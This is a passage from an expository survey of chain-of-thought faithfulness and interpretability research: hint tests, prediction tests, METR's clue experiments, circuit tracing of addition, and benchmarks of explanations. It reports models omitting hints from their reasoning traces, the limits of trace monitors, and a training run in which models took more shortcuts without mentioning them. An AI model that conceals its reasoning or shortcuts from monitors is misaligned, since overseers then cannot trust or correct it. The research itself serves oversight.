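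Real judges also disagree about as much as the invented ones. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4 per cent. Adding a panel of three language models, which reviewed the traces without such phrases, raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the 69.7 per cent reported above. The gap between the last two depended on the hint:

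| Hint | Phrases plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes it | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains it | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as acknowledging the hint. A trace might note the professor's opinion, then present a calculation as the real reason for choosing C. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified traces by whether the answer relied on the hint. For the professor hint, 883 traces counted as acknowledgements only under the more lenient method, and two only under the stricter one. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the models under one method and seventh under the other.

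The result also depends on which text the judge reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the trace and the visible answer separately for keywords. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model followed a hint, the keywords appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. Someone who reads only the answer will therefore miss most acknowledgements. The exact size of the gap is doubtful because the keywords included common words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which are likely to appear in a long trace whether or not it refers to the hint.

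### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can be incomplete without being false, because a short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over many layers and positions. In their tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the traces failed the hint test. But replacing such traces with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model and hint. Many of the traces that failed the hint test therefore passed a test of whether the answer depended on the trace.

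They also sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With c mentions among n samples, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, the result for Gemma 3 4B was close to 0.9, which Zaman and Srivastava take as evidence of incompleteness. For the other two models it stayed below 0.5, and for hints in metadata or visual markers, more samples hardly helped.

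A result of 0.9 is possible even when most traces omit the hint. If each trace had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, 16 traces would include at least one mention 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89 per cent of the time. The model can evidently write about the hint, but a reader usually gets one trace, which would probably not mention it.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a trace can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. Such a trace helps produce the answer, but a reader can't see from it that the hint influenced the answer. In the hiring example, the applicant's ethnicity could affect the decision in the same way, through a trace that raises doubts about experience and never mentions ethnicity.

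### Whether a reader can predict the model's behaviour

A prediction test checks whether someone can use the stated reasons to predict the model's answer to a new prompt. The trace doesn't have to list everything that affected the original answer. If it gives lack of experience as the reason for rejecting an applicant, the researcher can add five years of experience to the applicant's record, have someone predict the new decision from the trace, and then run the model to check.

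The new prompt has to stay close to the stated reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and answers that the hummingbird is heavier. If the next prompt asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, it would mostly test whether the reader knows how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

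To avoid artificial edits, Mayne and colleagues took their new prompts from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Each new case differed from the original in at most two details. Five language models predicted the answer of the model under study, first from its original answer alone and then with its explanation as well. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

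gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent. The main tests used explanations written for users, but tests of reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. The explanations therefore contain some information specific to the model, but they provided less than half of the possible improvement.

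Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. In predictions of income, misleading explanations were more likely when education or occupation changed, but not when a sensitive trait (sex, race or age) changed.

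Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model by rewarding reasoning traces from which a second model, the simulator, could predict the first model's answer to a changed question. Some changes removed a hint. Others inverted the question or asked it about something else. The researchers kept changes of this second kind only when the two models gave different answers, so that the simulator couldn't succeed by giving its own.

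For hints, they scored the simulator with

G-mean = √(share of influenced cases caught × share of uninfluenced cases cleared)

A simulator that always attributed the answer to the hint would score 0, because it would be right about every influenced case and wrong about all the others. Training raised this score by about 35 points, but it raised accuracy on the more varied questions by only about 2. The improvement also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. The models seem to have learned mostly to report a particular kind of influence, rather than to explain their answers in general.

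### Contradictions without a hint

Logic alone can sometimes predict how a model should answer a new prompt, given its explanation of an earlier answer. If a model explains why a river is south of another place, it should answer "no" when the question swaps the two names. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models of the time on 4,834 such pairs of questions, without adding hints or editing traces.

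Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned from their hemispheres and answered no. When the names were reversed, it again answered no, this time writing that "south of" had no practical meaning for places on different continents. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99 per cent of the time and to the second 63 per cent of the time.

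Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question, and its errors on the question it got wrong more often went in that direction. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

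The last figure doesn't conflict with the same model's 25 per cent mention rate in Anthropic's hint test. It is a share of all pairs, most of which the model answered consistently, while the hint test's rate covers only cases in which a hint had swayed the answer. The contradictions may also arise because the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls, and it then reasons honestly from different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because probes could detect some of the lean towards "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began, but they don't claim to have ruled it out.

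### The dispute over traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model. They argue that a faithful trace must be sound, affect the answer and disclose every relevant factor that affected it. Besides the hint tests, they cite silent corrections. In one example, a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use reasoning traces present them as a way to interpret the model. They want people to keep reading traces but check them by other means, including experiments on the model's internals.

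METR instead treats the trace as a scratchpad and expects it to be informative when the model can't do the task without it. Most hints in earlier tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which required doing a calculation or solving a riddle, and measured how well each model could solve them without a trace.

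In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown how it worked out the clue nor admitted using it. This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests, because a trace that shows the steps passes even if it gives a false origin for them. For example, if the clue is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2, a model could claim to have seen the numbers in a dream, calculate the result correctly and still pass. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues.

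METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues and decide whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and 96.2 per cent of those without. This is impressive, but o3 would be less useful as a monitor if the behaviour were rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, o3 would flag nearly all 10 but also about 38 of the others, so only about one flag in five would be correct. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt, because the models otherwise often ignored the clues.

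The two positions are largely compatible. Barez and colleagues deny that a trace fully explains how the model reached its answer, and METR doesn't claim that it does. They differ more in how they would use a trace. METR's results support reading it to detect complicated misbehaviour, but not accepting its stated reasons for a simple decision such as whom to interview. As models improve, they also probably need a trace for fewer tasks. METR's main results come from models released in 2025, and a clue that those models had to work out in writing may be trivial for a newer one.

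METR's argument also assumes that training hasn't taught the model to keep its reasoning out of the trace. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that acted directly on the written reasoning. This made terms related to shortcuts 61 per cent rarer, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

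## Comparing explanations of different objects for the same behaviour

A reader can usually check a reasoning trace only against the model's behaviour. Sometimes researchers also have an explanation of the same answer in terms of the model's features or weights, and it seems to disagree with the trace. Often the two answer different questions and can both be true, as could all four earlier claims about the Space Needle. Similarly, causal tracing and weight editing can favour different layers without either result being wrong.

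### Finding a test on which two explanations disagree

To tell whether two explanations conflict, a researcher first checks that both explain the same output on the same prompts, using the same measure, and then looks for an intervention whose result they predict differently. If there isn't one, no experiment can distinguish between them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers suppressed the latents for Texas and activated those for California. If the model relied only on a memorised link, its output should still have been "Austin", but it changed to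 "Sacramento". They also found signs of a memorised link operating alongside the two-step process, so the experiment refutes only the claim that the model uses the link alone.

Keeping the measure fixed includes using the same ablation details. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined three published circuits and found that their scores depended heavily on these details. Two of the circuits were much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely. Explanations that scored well in separate papers may therefore have been tested in different ways.

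### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave the same model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it arrived at 95. In simplified form, two paths run in parallel:

- *Approximate path:* latents for numbers of about the right size activate a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92.
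- *Last-digit path:* latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for adding two such numbers, which activates one for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the approximate path only has to be right to within about five. (The full diagram also has a path of medium precision.)

The intermediate latents, which work like entries in an addition table, are there for a mathematical reason. A latent adds up its inputs before its nonlinearity. If it is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the four totals satisfy

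f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

and if both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be. No latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the network needs a step in between.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in one word and, after it answered, asked how it got there. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9. The same latents as before produced the "95" in this conversation, so both explanations are about the same behaviour.

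The model's description is partly right. A 6 and a 9 do combine to give the final 5, and a reader who follows the description will correctly predict the model's answers to other sums. But any correct method of addition would predict them equally well, because the model got every test problem of this kind right.

The explanations disagree about the tens digit, which depends on the total of the last digits if the model carries, whereas parallel paths compute an approximate sum without that total. Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by setting groups of latents to the negative of their normal values. The paths were largely independent, which counts against carrying. Suppressing the latents for either last digit shut down the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, including the latents for a sum near 92. Suppressing the approximate latents didn't affect the last-digit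 path.

The model's outputs in these experiments are less decisive. With "ends in 6" suppressed, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. With "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91, although the same logic would give 92. Carrying could also produce both numbers, since 9 + 9 and 6 + 5 are both more than 9. A better test would insert last digits that need no carry, such as 1 and 2. The model should then answer 83 if it carries, or 93 if it uses the parallel paths, since 93 is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 3.

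Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The model described its method after giving the answer, so the description can't have helped produce the answer. If a model writes out the carrying before it answers, the answer may well depend on that text.

### How far to trust the replacement model

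The two paths are, strictly speaking, paths through a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku, to imitate the outputs of all the MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

MLP output at layer l ≈ D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

Here aₖ contains the activations of the latents that read from layer k, and Dₖₗ maps them to a contribution to layer l. For each prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's error and freeze the attention shares and normalisation at their original values. The corrections guarantee that the resulting model reproduces the original output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

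Other checks are more informative:

- Without the corrections, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80 per cent confident.
- The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.
- Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the diagrams had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating it.
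- When the researchers disturbed both the 18-layer model and its replacement, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

These results support claims about short links and broad groups of latents more strongly than claims about long chains. Some of the interventions are also weak tests, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next is almost certain to match the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's final output.

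Freezing attention also leaves out part of the computation. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The diagram showed that latents following the correct option's letter led to "B", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because attention selected that option. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

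Addition is one of the transcoder's best cases. Ameisen and colleagues could plot each latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, instead of guessing its meaning from samples of text. When they relied on samples, they made mistakes, such as taking the latent for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". They also cite earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons and found similar rules of thumb for size and last digits. That work also supports the general picture of parallel approximations, but the evidence for the exact links between latents comes only from the transcoder.

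### Benchmarks that score different units on one task

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a test much like the one with last digits that need no carry, but for other models. The test starts from the hypothesis that a model adds by carrying. A researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and on 30 + 47, which doesn't, then copies the value of the unit that supposedly holds the carry from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis and the choice of unit are right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such *interchange interventions* that give the predicted output.

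The same procedure works for other variables, such as the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions about an object's colour. *RAVEL* (2024) applies it to facts about one entity, as in the earlier SAE test that tried to make the model place Paris in Japan. The original *RAVEL* benchmark compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and the best was a version of *distributed alignment search* (DAS) trained both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the others. Guided by a hypothesis, DAS trains directions until swapping them produces the outputs the hypothesis predicts.

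*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives results for a range of units, including two that entrants in an open competition later added. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Unit | Position of the correct option | Carry | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |
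| Selected entries of the vector | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Selected SAE latents | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| DAS directions | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| DAS with a simple nonlinearity | – | 53 (65) | 70 (79) |
| DAS with an added MLP | 81 (94) | – | 70 (78) |

SAE latents did no better than the vector's own entries, which MIB calls neurons. This is a poor result for SAEs, because the axes of the residual stream are supposed to be arbitrary. The comparison favours DAS, however, because DAS could build new directions for the variable in question, while the masks the researchers trained for entries, components and latents could only select from a fixed list. The scores measure how well each unit helps to verify an existing hypothesis, not how well it helps to find one.

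They also give only modest evidence that the models compute a carry. DAS located the position of the correct option almost perfectly in its best layer, but it located the carry in only 65 per cent of tests, compared with 45 per cent for copying the whole vector. Llama 3.1 may compute a carry only partly or only on some sums, or DAS may have failed to find it. In Gemma 2 2B, no unit scored above 44 per cent.

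The later nonlinear methods greatly improved the results for cities. But Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, so a high score could mean that the added network learned the variable itself. They call for more controls. The random networks used to test SAEs would be an obvious one.

MIB's other half compares circuits. A method ranks the model's parts, and the benchmark keeps a top-ranked share of them and gives the rest their values from a different prompt. If m is the gap between the logits of the two prompts' answers, faithfulness is

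f = (m with the circuit − m with nothing kept) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing kept)

One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance of f from 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. For arithmetic in Llama 3.1, random circuits scored 0.75. With the gradient method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), circuits made of whole components scored 0.18 and circuits made of single connections between components scored 0.00. Part of the gap between components and connections arises because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections. The benchmark's other score rewards parts that improve performance, and a different competition entry did best on each score.

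Mueller and colleagues called for standard comparisons between types of unit in their survey, and MIB provides them for units inside the network. It doesn't score input tokens, weight edits or reasoning traces, and its tasks require an immediate answer. Its tests of variables also leave out prompts that the model gets wrong. Researchers still have to design their own comparison between a written account and an internal one, as in the case of adding 36 and 59.

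### Several explanations that pass every test

Even a well-designed comparison may not identify a single best explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

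They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, the neurons of each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that acted as the algorithms' intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both", for instance, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons that scored perfectly on interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm.

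Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but identify different algorithms or different places in the network. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible. Yet each of the 159 matches correctly predicts what happens when someone changes its neurons. The matches conflict only if each is supposed to be the only algorithm the network uses.

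Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but is also trained to do far more, so the experiments don't show how many explanations to expect for one of its behaviours. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple explanations disappears at scale should show why.

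One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but give identical predictions. Likewise, a researcher who wants to change an output needs only one explanation that correctly identifies what to change. The reply is weaker when the goal is to make sure that a model can no longer do something, because disabling one circuit may leave others that produce the same behaviour.

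Méloux and colleagues discuss further conditions that could narrow the choice to a single explanation. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. A stricter condition, from the theory of causal abstraction, requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. Another option is to require success on several criteria, such as the five evaluation dimensions from Barez and colleagues.

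Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add the condition that a circuit should not depend on a few of the examples used to find it. Their method deletes examples at random, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this many times. It keeps a part if the share of searches that include it is above a threshold τ. If p is the probability of deleting each example, the decision to include a part stays the same under any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

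r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4. The method estimates the shares from a limited number of searches, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence. In GPT-2 small, circuits found this way used up to 80 per cent fewer connections and were at least as accurate. The method removes explanations that reflect accidents of the dataset. It doesn't choose between two stable circuits, and a different search method could lead to a different stable circuit.

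### Units made of a role and a filler

The explanations compared so far also share an assumption that may be wrong, namely that a list of directions is enough to describe what a vector represents. If the vector for a sentence were just the sum of vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks multiply a vector for each element, the *filler*, by a vector for its position, the *role*:

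vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the result. Suppose the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without W and b, the pair CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). Adding the values without roles would give 4 for both pairs.

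To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to a network's vectors, then replaced those vectors with the formula's output and let the rest of the network run as usual. Behaviour changed little in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven large language models. They studied one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, more closely on arithmetic, logic, code and language. Changing a role in the vector also had the expected effect. When they edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer.

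Under the formula, each pair of word and role has its own direction, W(f ⊗ r), so "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have different directions. An explanation that treats each direction separately would need 100,000 of them for 10,000 words in ten roles, while the formula builds them from 10,010 vectors. McCoy and colleagues also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the model stored each pair separately, the sentences used for fitting would have given no information about the new pair. A list of SAE latents could therefore contain a correct entry for every pair and still leave out how the model forms them.

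McCoy and colleagues tested tasks whose roles are fairly clear in advance, such as subject and object or first and second operand. The roles to use for ordinary prose are less obvious. The researchers also note that other mathematical schemes can bind fillers to roles, so a close fit with one scheme doesn't rule out that another would fit equally well.
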